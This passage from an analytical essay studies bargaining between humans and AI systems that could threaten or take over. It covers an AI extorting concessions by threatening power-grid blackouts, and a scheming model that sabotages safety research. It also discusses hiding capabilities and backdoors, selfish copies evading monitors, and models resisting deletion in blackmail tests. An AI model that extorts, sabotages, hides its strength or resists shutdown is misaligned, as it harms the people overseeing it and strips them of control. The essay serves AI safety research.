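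Peace is harder to reach in that example than it would be in the AI case. The example's payments rise without limit, which is impossible when two sides are dividing a fixed total, and the outcome of its war is certain. A real war is a gamble, which risk-averse people dislike. Suppose humans value any share at its square root. A 0.7 chance of getting 0.8 of the total is then worth the same to them as a certain 0.39, whereas risk-neutral humans would want at least 0.56. Risk aversion therefore makes humans willing to concede more for peace in general, but less willing to accept deals that give them nearly everything now and very little later. Those may be the only deals that an AI about to become much stronger can offer.

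### Threats in small doses

Shavell and Spier find that a threat extracts no money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, but they assume that the threatener can carry it out only once. An AI that would lose by fighting may still have something to bargain with if it can act on its threat more than once. With access to a power grid, for example, it could black out one town for an hour and then threaten further blackouts.

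Schwarz and Sonin show how much difference this makes. Their aggressor can take a visible step that might start a war but probably won't, which they call brinkmanship. Suppose the AI would lose 10 in an open conflict and values the concessions it wants at 2. If humans stop conceding, a threat to start a war isn't credible, because the AI would lose 10 by carrying it out. With a step that has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, it loses 1 on average, but gains 1.8 on average if the concessions resume in the other nine cases. The AI takes the step because humans who saw it ignore a refusal would never concede again. Humans concede because they expect it to take the step every time they stop. The AI can then extract almost as much from humans as they would lose in a war, even though it would also be hurt by one.

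The paper's example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. When his superiors recalled him, he threatened to reveal the letters unless he got money and permission to stay. Publishing them all would have made him a hated traitor in both countries, and the French crown did not take him seriously. After he published a pamphlet with a few small extracts and hints, France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

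This weakens a comforting result from the one-round model. A satisfied AI has no reason to start a war, but it may still gain from small acts of sabotage, so humans can't dismiss its threats. The theory doesn't predict that the AI's threats will succeed, though, because the same game has other stable outcomes. In one, humans never concede anything and the AI never acts. In some others, humans make concessions but the AI still takes a dangerous step every few years. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Humans who could withstand a short blackout, and had shown that they would, might be able to establish the outcome without concessions.

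### Criminals who come back

Human extortionists have the same trouble making credible promises. Leppamaki (2025) bases a model of blackmail on the fact that a blackmailer cannot commit to staying away after being paid.

Ransomware gangs sell keys that unlock encrypted files and promises to delete stolen data. A key is useful as soon as it works, and the gang can't take it back. A promise to delete data is much weaker, because the victim can't check that no copy remains. In December 2024 a hacker stole student and teacher records from PowerSchool, an American company that sells software to schools. The company paid for assurances that the data was gone, but in May 2025 school districts began to receive new demands based on the same data.

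The case fits the theory of lump sums, though one case cannot show how often paying fails. The thief had the money, the company had promised no further payments, and the data was still valuable. The case also shows that whoever takes the payment may not control every copy of what they are selling. An AI that promised restraint for all its copies might have the same problem once they ran in different places under different pressures.

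In most other respects, the comparison makes the AI look more trustworthy than it is. However much a school pays a gang, the stolen records don't become more damaging, the police remain stronger than the gang, and the school can improve its security before the next demand. Paying an AI in compute strengthens both its next threat and its defences. A gang also has a reason to keep its word, because future victims will stop paying if they hear that payment achieves nothing. An AI that expects to be able to take whatever it wants doesn't need to reassure future victims.

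### An AI that still needs people

Dependence can restrain an AI even if fighting would do it no harm, because the resources it wins may be worth less without the people who kept them running. Mohseni represents this with a number called independence, the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with all resources but no human help. The number ranges from 0, where the AI could produce nothing alone, to 1, where it doesn't need people.

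Suppose an AI's independence is 0.6. Human cooperation provides the other 40 percent of its full output, so it would give up as much as 0.40 of all resources to keep that cooperation. If taking over by force would also destroy a fifth of all resources, a certain victory would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the AI. Humans could then keep up to 0.52, compared with 0.20 if the AI did not need them.

Mohseni asks whether such a bargain would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. That depends on the share of resources they need, which falls as AI makes resources more productive. In the formula behind Mohseni's computed examples, if resources become five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. Trade alone can then keep people that well off, as long as the AI's independence is below 0.8 and a fifth is enough to keep human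 labour and institutions functioning. The AI's capability does not affect the 0.8 limit, because it raises what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with people in the same proportion.

An AI that needs humans may still give them little in return. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, it gives them only enough to keep them working or what they could get if bargaining failed, whichever is more. Either could leave them worse off than before AI. If AIs competed for human help, humans would get more, but never more than the value of that help. Competition between humans would reduce what they get, and Mohseni finds that if any of several identical groups could supply what the AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal. For example, three countries that made the same chips would have little leverage unless they acted together.

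The most serious weakness of dependence as a safeguard is that the AI can work to end it, and the concession may help. An AI could use the compute it gained to design robots that maintain power stations and build chips. Mohseni compares this to the American population of horses and mules, which fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. An AI might also attack before it can replace human workers. If it could seize power and force people to keep working without their consent, it would lose much less by attacking than its dependence suggests.

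### Trade with an AI that owns property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make peace more valuable by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They start from a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

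A contract not to attack would not help, because if either side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue. Humans also cannot solve the problem just by promising not to switch the AI off. They would lose roughly as much from that promise as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later. Such a promise also works only for some payoffs. If a side that attacks alone gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, both sides still have reason to fight, but no concession of this kind is both large enough to satisfy the AI and small enough for humans to keep.

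But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as compute in return for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein argue that the profits from many small trades would eventually exceed the profit from an attack. In their game, attacking a peaceful opponent brings an extra 2,000. If trade were worth 300 a year to the AI and it did not discount the future, seven years of trade would be worth more than the attack. But if the AI expected humans to attack rather than leave it alone for those seven years, it would do better to attack as well, since the trade would never happen.

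The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a much stronger AI "may simply not need anything from humans", though they expect that point to come later than many people think. Even an AI that was better at every task might leave some to humans, because its time would be worth more elsewhere. Economists call this comparative advantage. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something. To keep their standard of living through trade, they must add more value than the AI could get from the resources they need. If the AI could use the energy that supports a worker to run computing that did more than the worker, it would gain by taking the energy.

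An extortionist may also combine trade with threats. An AI that sells vaccines has more to lose from a war, but it could still threaten the power grid whenever it wanted a better price. Trade gives the AI a reason not to attack, but does much less to discourage it from making demands.

### An AI that taxes people

Trade requires an AI that is willing to pay for what it wants. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers what would happen if an AI far stronger than any government could take what it wanted. In the paper's example, an AI that makes paperclips wants zinc, which humans produce. If it takes all the zinc at once, people who have lost everything will produce less in future. It could instead tax them, leaving them enough to make production worthwhile.

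Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 10 now and 1 in every later round, while taxing brings it 4 in every round. The AI prefers to tax if its discount factor is above two-thirds, the point at which both plans are worth 12. Thompson thinks a digital AI would probably be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead. An AI that expects its developer to delete it seems less likely to be that patient.

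Two other restraints might work where this one fails. If several AIs rule different areas and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much will lose its producers to a rival. And if an AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on, so that robbery is hardly worth the effort. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. This second idea in the model comes from work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. It protects only what has not been produced yet, so humans could refuse to make next year's chips, but refusing would not protect the data centres they have already built.

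Thompson concludes that full predation requires humans to have no effective sanctions and no way out, and the AI to be impatient. The argument depends just as much on a fourth condition, that the AI earns more from people than it could earn by replacing them. Suppose the AI could use the land, mines and power stations to produce 5 a round by itself. Taking everything would then bring 10 now and 5 in every later round, which is better than getting 4 a round from taxing people, however patient the AI is. A more patient AI would have even more reason to take everything, because it would care more about the extra 1 in every later round.

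A tax is also very different from the deal that humans thought they were making. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, and expects a patient AI to give its slaves food, medical care and education if that increased their output. Such an AI might never attack, but it would break any promise not to make new demands.

### An AI that no longer needs anyone

A fully self-sufficient AI has no reason to trade with people or tax them, but it may have no reason to fight them either. Barnett (2024) argues this in a discussion below the essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. As humans become less important to the economy, AIs can harm them more easily but gain less from doing so. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, but they would if they ran the major governments.

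The argument is strongest for an AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy. Suppose an AI wants only to run one data centre indefinitely. It can get everything it wants through peace. If it went to war, it would gain nothing extra by winning, and even a 1 percent chance of defeat would be a chance of losing everything. Such an AI would keep its word even if fighting destroyed nothing and it didn't need humans at all.

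But the AI also has to feel safe. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that humans will eventually switch it off, a war with a 1 percent chance of failure looks better than peace. Mohseni agrees with Barnett about humans who want only material comfort, but shows that if humans also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them to some extent, even if its goals are modest. The better the correction works, the more the AI has to care, because it gives up more by letting humans correct it. Humans could reassure the AI by giving up the off-switch, but they would then be relying on its goals being as modest as it claimed.

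A commenter on Barnett's essay objects that an AI that has extorted money once could make the same threat five minutes later and demand far more. The deals would get worse as humans lost the ability to resist, until the AI offered them only a painless death. Each deal could still be better for both sides than fighting. Barnett replies that such extortion would not leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth that people could still retire comfortably.

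That reply assumes some of the new wealth reaches people who have nothing left to bargain with. Barnett is right that a self-sufficient AI might leave humans alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI could ruin people without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. People clear forests without wishing harm to the animals in them. Thompson suggests that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit such damage, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that had no use for anything they owned.

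An extortionist is also unlikely to be indifferent to humans, because its threat shows that they have something it wants, at least at that moment. Barnett's argument would begin to apply only once the AI had got what it wanted and could get any more it needed elsewhere.

### An AI that cares about people

Concern for humans could restrain an AI that has no other reason to hold back. In Mohseni's model, the AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own goal and human welfare. The weight on human welfare is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the AI cares about humans.

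Suppose the AI is fully independent and people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI's output from all resources would be 1, it has to give humans' payoff a weight of at least 0.24 to leave them that fifth. At an output of 10 the minimum weight is 0.76, and at 100 it is 0.97. The minimum rises because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with every unit it leaves to humans, so it has to care more about them. The exact figures depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs, but the minimum rises towards 1 in any units.

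This result assumes an AI that can always use more resources and gets more out of each unit as it becomes more capable. If its goal has a limit, the weight it needs is also limited. Economic growth could also help. If human productivity always kept pace with the AI's capability, a weight of about 0.73 could be enough at any level of capability, even for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep pace forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

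Training may also make an AI care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. If an AI gives human welfare a weight of 0.9, but half of that weight is really on a measure its choices cannot affect, it bargains like an AI with a weight of 0.82. That might be enough to keep an AI of modest ability to its word, but not a very capable one.

A threat against the power grid is evidence that the AI cares little about people. An AI that gave their welfare a weight near 1 would be unlikely to risk cutting off hospitals to get a data centre. It might do so if it believed it could use the machines to help people even more, but its restraint would then depend on whether it still thought the deal was good for them.

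Even if the original AI sincerely cares about humans, selfish variants can displace it as copies multiply. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs that keep more resources multiply faster. If caring AIs leave humans 20 percent of their resources, a variant that leaves nothing will spread unless it can expect to lose at least 20 percent to punishment. Monitors who catch half of these variants and confiscate half of their resources impose an expected loss of 25 percent, which is enough. If they catch only 30 percent of the variants, the expected loss falls to 15 percent and the selfish variants take over. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, monitoring gets worse as the selfish variants spread. After a release of the weights, humans might not know how many copies there were to monitor.

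## Concessions that leave the balance of power alone

Humans could also look for a concession that does not strengthen the AI at all. In the grid case, the data centre doubled the share that the AI needs to stay peaceful, from 0.24 to 0.48. A concession that the AI valued but could not use in a fight would leave the share at 0.24.

The concession also can't be made all at once, because the AI would keep it even if it attacked. So humans need to offer something that is useless as a weapon and that they have not yet fully handed over.

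### Payment held until humans are secure

In 2025 Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris proposed withholding most of the payment until the AI could no longer use it against anyone. Their Redwood Research essay, *Making deals with early schemers*, concerns AIs that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its scenario, a model called CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading AI company by March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but expects to fail, so it mostly does its work but sabotages safety research where nobody is likely to notice. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which can do all of the company's AI research and eventually takes over.

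A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented this. The company would donate money earmarked for CoCo-Q's interests to a foundation whose trustees would be bound to those interests as firmly as the law allows. In return, CoCo-Q would demonstrate that it was misaligned, report the security holes it knew about and stop its sabotage. The company would train CoCo-Q on documents about the deal so that its other instances would know what they had agreed to.

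Once humans had partly confirmed its cooperation, CoCo-Q could spend some of the money on anything harmless. Most of it would stay invested in escrow until society had safely come through the arrival of powerful AI. Investigators with much better tools would then search the stored records for signs that CoCo-Q had cheated. An earlier proposal, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, gives the same reason for paying late: both checking and paying will be very cheap by then.

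Money in escrow can't be spent on chips, so it does not raise p. The information CoCo-Q hands over should make it harder for later AIs to win. CoCo-Q collects only if humans are still around to pay, which gives it what Redwood Research calls "equity in a future where humans are in control".

Either side could cheat. CoCo-Q could report minor security holes and hide the most useful one, hoping that the later investigation never happens or finds nothing, and humans could refuse to pay. The deal also fails if the AI is too impatient. An AI that discounts the future by 10 percent a year needs about 60 percent more money if it has to wait five years, and one that cares only about today won't accept a delayed payment of any size.

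Redwood Research limits the proposal to AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. At p = 0.01, fighting is worth only 0.008 to the AI, and a newer model will soon replace it. The AI could help that model take over and hope for a reward, but the newer model may have different goals and can't make promises before it exists. Humans can already negotiate openly with the AI. A much stronger AI might want a large part of the future in return for cooperating, and it would have less reason to believe that humans would hand over so much.

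### An early deal and a ransom

If the company never makes CoCo-Q an offer, it misses some useful evidence and carries on as before, whereas a government that refuses the extortionist's demand may lose the grid. CoCo-Q offers something that makes humans safer, while the extortionist offers only to refrain from causing harm, and it can usually repeat the threat.

The line between a deal and a ransom can be unclear. Redwood Research's list of things to buy includes an end to sabotage and a promise not to try to take over the company, so part of the payment would be for not doing harm. The payment isn't a ransom, because CoCo-Q made no threat and the company made the offer. But if AIs learn that sabotage earns them an offer, some may begin sabotaging to get one. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays $5,000 for each piece of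 evidence of past scheming. An AI might respond by scheming so that it can sell the evidence. The company could remove most of that incentive by paying the same amount for any answer that later proves true, including "I have nothing to confess".

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) finds a similar problem in a promise to compensate AIs enough that they never regret helping. An AI that would happily destroy humanity gives up more by helping than one with scruples about hurting people, so it would get more compensation. AIs might make themselves more aggressive to get more. This problem is worse with a ransom, because the whole amount depends on how much harm the AI is willing and able to do.

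Publicity also affects deals and ransoms differently. Redwood Research wants deals to appear in the training data of later AIs, so that those AIs know humans keep their promises. Reports of a ransom would reach later AIs in the same way and teach them that threats work. A government that answers the grid threat by paying into escrow may leave p unchanged and still encourage the next AI to make a threat.

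### Very small payments

A payment can also be too small to matter in a fight. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses an example in which the AI's utility from wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Utility can never exceed 1, and an AI with $394 is already at 0.98, so it would gain little more from having the entire universe. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of taking over and will have nothing if it fails, so rebelling is worth 0.50. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.98, or about 0.50, which is just enough to keep it from rebelling. Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

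The table extends the example to other probabilities and compares Forethought's AI with a risk-neutral one. It leaves out the damage a fight would do.

| AI's chance of taking over | Its estimate of the chance that humans pay | Promise the risk-averse AI needs | Promise a risk-neutral AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | $41 | 33% of everything |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | $89 | 59% of everything |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | $82 | 56% of everything |
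| 0.5 | 0.51 | $394 | 98% of everything |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | No promise is enough | No promise is enough |

Ten cents a day would barely change p. Forethought compares this concession to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. They already command troops, so the wine hardly helps them stage a coup, but it gives them something to lose.

The offer works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so Forethought does not expect it to restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. Extortion makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose the same AI, which values $100 at 0.63, has a 90 percent chance of extorting that sum and would otherwise get nothing. The attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.63, or 0.57, to it. If it thinks humans are 51 percent likely to keep their word, no promise can be worth more than 0.51 to it, however large. Payment therefore has to look more likely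 than the AI's safest threat is to succeed, and a small threat may be much safer than an attempted takeover. Forethought makes a similar point about theft, noting that an AI that was too risk-averse would steal $10 with near certainty rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment.

Developers would also have to train the AI to be risk-averse before it could threaten anyone. Such training is of little use to a government that has just received a demand from an AI that isn't risk-averse.

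### Compute that humans host

If an AI wants more than a small amount of money, humans could give it computing time on machines that they own and run. Redwood Research suggests that a foundation might buy computing time for an AI to reflect on its values. Because humans can stop the machines, the AI would lose its remaining time if it attacked.

The effect on p depends on what the AI computes and what it keeps afterward. An AI that says it is reflecting on its values might be planning its next demand. Cutting the machine off from the internet would not be enough if the AI could remember a plan, or a newly discovered flaw in the grid's software, after the session ended. Under a stricter arrangement, an agreed program would run in isolation and humans would inspect the results before the AI saw them.

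However, strict conditions make a payment less valuable to the AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Most AIs would prefer payments they can spend freely, because unrestricted money and compute serve almost any goal. But payments that offer both freedom and influence are also the most likely to help an AI take over. Finnveden suggests that a developer could offer an AI as much as $1 billion in exchange for convincing evidence that it is misaligned, and let it spend the money however it wants as long as the spending does not raise the risk of a takeover. The safety and value of this offer depend on who judges the risk. A lax judge could approve something dangerous, while a hostile one could veto every request so that the AI could never use the money.

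A slight rise in p need not ruin the arrangement, because humans could make up for it by conceding slightly more. It would be worse if the AI used its hours on the machine to escape, because humans would both lose the concession's main safeguard and face a stronger AI.

### Goods the AI values for themselves

Some AIs might want things that would not help them in a fight. Transformer mentions anecdotal evidence that Claude, when free to spend tokens as it likes, makes fractal images. Finnveden's suggestions include high reward scores and a promise not to run copies of the AI on certain inputs. These concessions would not change p, and the AI could verify some of them quickly.

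There is little evidence about how much such payments influence an AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object openly to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money made no more difference than an offer to take the model's objections to Fish. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants AIs to object openly, but it doesn't show that a payment can buy off an AI that wants power.

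Finnveden points out that AIs with only short-term wants pose less of a takeover risk, so humans gain less by trading with them. The payment would be most useful for an AI that would like power but would settle for enough of something else. Humans would have to be sure that the AI wanted this other thing for its own sake. A commenter on Finnveden's notes imagines a dangerous AI that claims to have short-term preferences and asks for scientific simulations, which it then uses to improve its chances of taking over.

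Goods that are easy to provide also give the developer little leverage. According to the taxonomy, if a developer could satisfy an AI at almost no cost, it might be wrong to make the AI earn it. But an AI that gets what it wants, such as fractals, however it behaves has no reason to behave well to get it. If other people can supply the same goods, they can also outbid the developer for the AI's cooperation.

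### Weights kept in human custody

Humans could promise never to delete an AI's weights and to keep a copy in secure storage. The AI might then run again, and p would stay the same unless someone stole the copy. This would address at least part of the problem in the blackmail tests, where the models expected their developers to wipe them that afternoon.

Another commenter on Finnveden's notes recommends storing AIs instead of deleting them as a standing policy, with the developer running each one from time to time. The reply is that an AI sent to fetch coffee can't do so whether it is stored or deleted. An AI that wants to finish a job therefore still has a reason to resist, even though storage would satisfy one that wants to survive.

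Storage helps the other designs even if it is not enough by itself. Redwood Research wants developers to keep the weights and records so that later investigators can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal. If the weights are gone, there may also be no AI left to compensate. Humans could easily break a promise to store the weights, because an AI in storage cannot notice that they have been deleted.

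### Capability given up in exchange

If a concession makes the AI stronger, the AI could give up some other source of strength at the same time. Chadefaux asks why rising states don't do this more often to avoid preventive wars. In his model, two states bargain over both territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. If both states know everything relevant and those resources are separate from the territory, they never fight, however large or fast the coming shift in power.

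Chadefaux's historical examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had announced that it would build a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain. Under the treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than it appears in the historical record, because a state that expects its growth to cause alarm may quietly decide not to grow.

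In the grid case, the data centre raises the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose the AI also reveals every way it can get into the grid, humans close them all, and this lowers its chance back to 0.3. The AI then has the compute it wanted, but fighting is worth no more to it than before.

The AI could lose its share if it gave up too much of its strength. If it holds a share of 0.24 and fighting would destroy a fifth of everything, humans would prefer to fight only if the AI's chance of winning fell below 0.05. The AI could therefore give up most of its strength and still keep its share, as long as humans would have to fight to take it back. If the share consists of hosted compute, humans can switch it off without a fight. That makes hosted compute safe for humans, but it also gives the AI a reason to keep some weapons.

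Trading in small steps would help only a little. Humans could switch on a tenth of the data centre each time the AI revealed a tenth of its access, but the AI's power might hardly fall until it gave up its last way into the grid, since one may be enough to cause a blackout. Chadefaux accepts that sudden drops in power like this can defeat the bargain.

Hidden capability is a bigger problem. When the AI reveals a security hole, humans can close it, and it stays closed whatever the AI intended, but they can't check that it was the last one. The taxonomy gives a similar example of an AI that reveals code with a backdoor and keeps another way in for later. Humans who are deceived may also offer too little. If they believe the AI's chance has fallen to 0.1 when it is still 0.3, they may cut its share to 0.08 and provoke an attack that they thought would leave the AI worse off.

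Knowledge is hard to give up. Chadefaux responds that states also need material resources to use their knowledge, so Luxembourg will never rival Russia however advanced its technology. An AI similarly needs chips. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a machine that someone else had rented, so humans may not know how many chips an AI can access.

Growth outside the exchange can undo it, as in Chadefaux's example of a rising state that gives up tanks while its economy keeps growing. An AI that surrendered 0.3 of its chance of winning this year could regain it next year through better software, and humans would need a new concession each time this happened. Peace is also less likely in his model when there are three players, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour is weaker against another. An AI might likewise refuse to disarm for one government because it feared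 other governments or rival AIs.

### Goldstein's caps

Humans can impose some limits themselves, so they don't always need the AI to offer restraint. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. These limits would work well alongside a harmless payment, because the payment would give the AI a sufficient share and the limits would keep that share sufficient.

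Goldstein's doubts about measuring capability also apply to the cap. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate in any obvious way into a chance of winning a conflict, and AIs and humans have never fought a war that could serve as a guide. The proposal therefore includes better tests of abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games.

The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of how much more humans must concede when they measure p poorly. Suppose they estimate p at 0.3 but could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. To be sure of satisfying the AI, they have to assume p is 0.4 and concede 0.32 instead of 0.24. If they could be wrong by more than 0.25, a safe offer would exceed the 0.44 they are willing to concede. They would then have to either risk offering too little or fight an AI that might have settled for much less. An AI that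 hides its strength during testing makes the error larger.

Like a halt, a cap has to cover every source of growth, including better software. A company that capped only its own AI might also lose its best defence against a rival's stronger system.

Goldstein also suggests that humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, to help both sides recognise limits in a war. A border might keep a conflict small, but this concession could shift the balance of power. Humans would no longer be able to inspect what the AIs were computing or switch off their electricity without invading.

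### Whom the AI has to trust

Escrow protects humans because the AI cannot collect the money until the humans are secure. But once they are secure, the AI has no way to make them pay. This is Fearon's commitment problem with the sides reversed, since the AI now grows weaker while it waits.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning will fall from 0.3 to zero by the time payment is due. Even if shutting it down would still destroy a fifth of everything, humans would have no reason to leave it more than 0.2, and it can expect 0.24 from fighting now. A patient AI that does not believe the promise will therefore fight before humans become secure. If humans could shut it down without damage by then, they would have no selfish reason to leave it anything.

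The table shows how much trust the AI needs if its whole share comes through a deferred payment. It again assumes that fighting destroys a fifth of everything, that the AI is risk-neutral and that humans intend to pay.

| AI's chance of winning now (p) | Value of fighting for the AI | Most that humans will promise | Least trust the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.208 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 55% |
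| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 78% |

An AI like CoCo-Q can accept a promise it thinks is probably false, but an AI strong enough to threaten a power grid may need to believe that humans are more likely than not to hand over nearly half of everything. Finnveden illustrates how far short of that level of trust humans might fall. In the example, humans promise half of all future resources, there is a 50 percent chance that they would follow through, and the AI halves that chance because it can't easily trust what it sees. The promise is then worth an eighth of everything to the AI, enough to deter one with a 10 percent chance of success. At that 25 percent level of trust, the calculation behind the table allows no deal with an AI whose chance of winning is above about 8 percent.

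The AI would have good reasons to doubt an offer. Its developer controls almost everything it sees, can train it on false documents, and can wipe its memory and rerun the same negotiation to learn the least it will accept. Researchers regularly put AIs in invented situations to see what they do, so a real offer may look like another test. AIs cannot own property, and even a sincere company cannot bind the governments that will be in power when the payment is due.

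Several proposals are meant to make promises to AIs more believable. Transformer reports that Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton want developers to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and to compensate AIs they deceive during safety tests. Developers would have to stop lying wherever the tag appeared, including in some tests that now depend on deception. Forethought puts most weight on actually paying AIs, since a long record of small payments is cheap to build. That record would be weaker evidence about a promise as large as half the universe.

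The taxonomy gives a more hopeful view of whether an AI could recognise a real offer. It argues that an AI capable enough to be dangerous will probably be doing AI research, and will therefore know how well developers can plant false beliefs. The AI could then judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would be harder than honouring it. This seems plausible for a model that works inside an AI company. But the argument requires the AI to have at least one source of information that developers cannot convincingly fake, and the taxonomy says that current AIs have none.

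It therefore recommends payments that the AI can verify soon and humans cannot take back. Such payments would largely solve the humans' credibility problem, but an extortionist could keep the payment and still attack the next day. Small, regular instalments are a reasonable compromise, because neither side can lose more than one instalment by trusting the other. They work only while the balance of power is fairly steady. If the AI grows weaker, humans may stop paying, and if it grows stronger, it may ask for more.

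An extortionist may refuse all of these designs. It asked for a data centre, and humans are offering money it can't spend yet or machine time they can cut off. An AI that wanted power to use against them would refuse, but so would one that only distrusted them, so refusal would not prove which it was. They could learn more by offering, up front, something harmless that they could not take back. A distrustful AI with modest aims would have reason to accept, while an AI that wanted leverage would still insist on the data centre.

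## Whether an AI could bind itself

Escrow and instalments work around a promise that nobody can enforce. An AI might be able to enforce the promise on itself, because it is software, which can be rewritten and, at least in principle, read. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that an AI can commit to erasing private information it has been given, whereas people cannot forget at will. The paper defines a commitment as making it impossible or costly to go back on a course of action, and considers the commitment credible if others believe the actor will follow through. An AI might bind itself in this way and still fail to convince others that it will follow through.

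### Code, successors and decision theories

Suppose the AI gives a short program its access to the power grid. At noon the program checks whether the AI has received the data centre. If it has, the program deletes the passwords to the grid, and if not, it cuts the power. As long as nobody can alter the program, humans who read it know that handing over the data centre will keep the power on. But the program covers only this one threat, and the AI can still look for another way into the grid later.

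A broader promise has to be part of the AI itself. The behaviour of today's models depends on billions of learned numbers, so an AI would have to bind itself by retraining, which amounts to changing its goals. Suppose an AI has a share of 0.34 and its chance of winning has risen to 0.6, which makes fighting worth 0.48 to it. If it has made itself dislike breaking its promise as much as losing 0.15 of the total, attacking is worth only 0.33, slightly less than its share, so it doesn't attack. The dislike has to be stronger if the AI's power keeps growing. At a 0.9 chance of winning, it would have to outweigh a gain of 0.38.

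The AI could also give the resources to a successor. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that AIs might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. In the grid case, humans could give the data centre to a second, simpler system that would run the first AI's scientific calculations and reject any job involving the grid. Humans could inspect this system more easily, but the arrangement restrains the first AI only if it can't take the machines from its successor.

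*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more ambitious version in which two superintelligent AIs jointly supervise the building of a third that both trust. They hand over power to it in small amounts until it can carry out their deal. Humans would be a weak partner in such a project because the AI would understand the design much better than they would.

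An AI might also bind itself through its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses what to do. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take him to town only if she expects him to pay on arrival. Once in town, a man who considers only what his next act will cause has no reason to pay, and the driver foresees this and leaves him behind. A man who follows whatever policy would have served him best in the desert would pay, so the driver takes him.

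An AI might follow a theory of the second kind, such as updateless decision theory, but that would help humans only if they could judge whether it would keep its promises as reliably as the driver judges the man. If they would give the data centre to any AI that made the right promises, its willingness to keep them would not affect what it received. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that such an AI would have no reason to keep its word.

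Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's game of attack and peace. Each prisoner does better by informing on the other, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both inform. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a program called FairBot that stays silent if and only if it can prove that its opponent will too. Two FairBots always stay silent, even if they are written in different programming languages. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about what a large AI model will do.

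### Bargaining when both sides can commit

Even perfectly credible commitments would not guarantee a deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center, considers two AIs that dispute a resource. Each eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that uses information about the situation and the other's program to determine what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

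Before two AIs know each other's final programs, each can commit to constraints on its own program and make them verifiable, perhaps using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings. The constraints can be partial. For example, an AI could rule out accepting less than half and leave everything else open, or leave later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. Each AI can also open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

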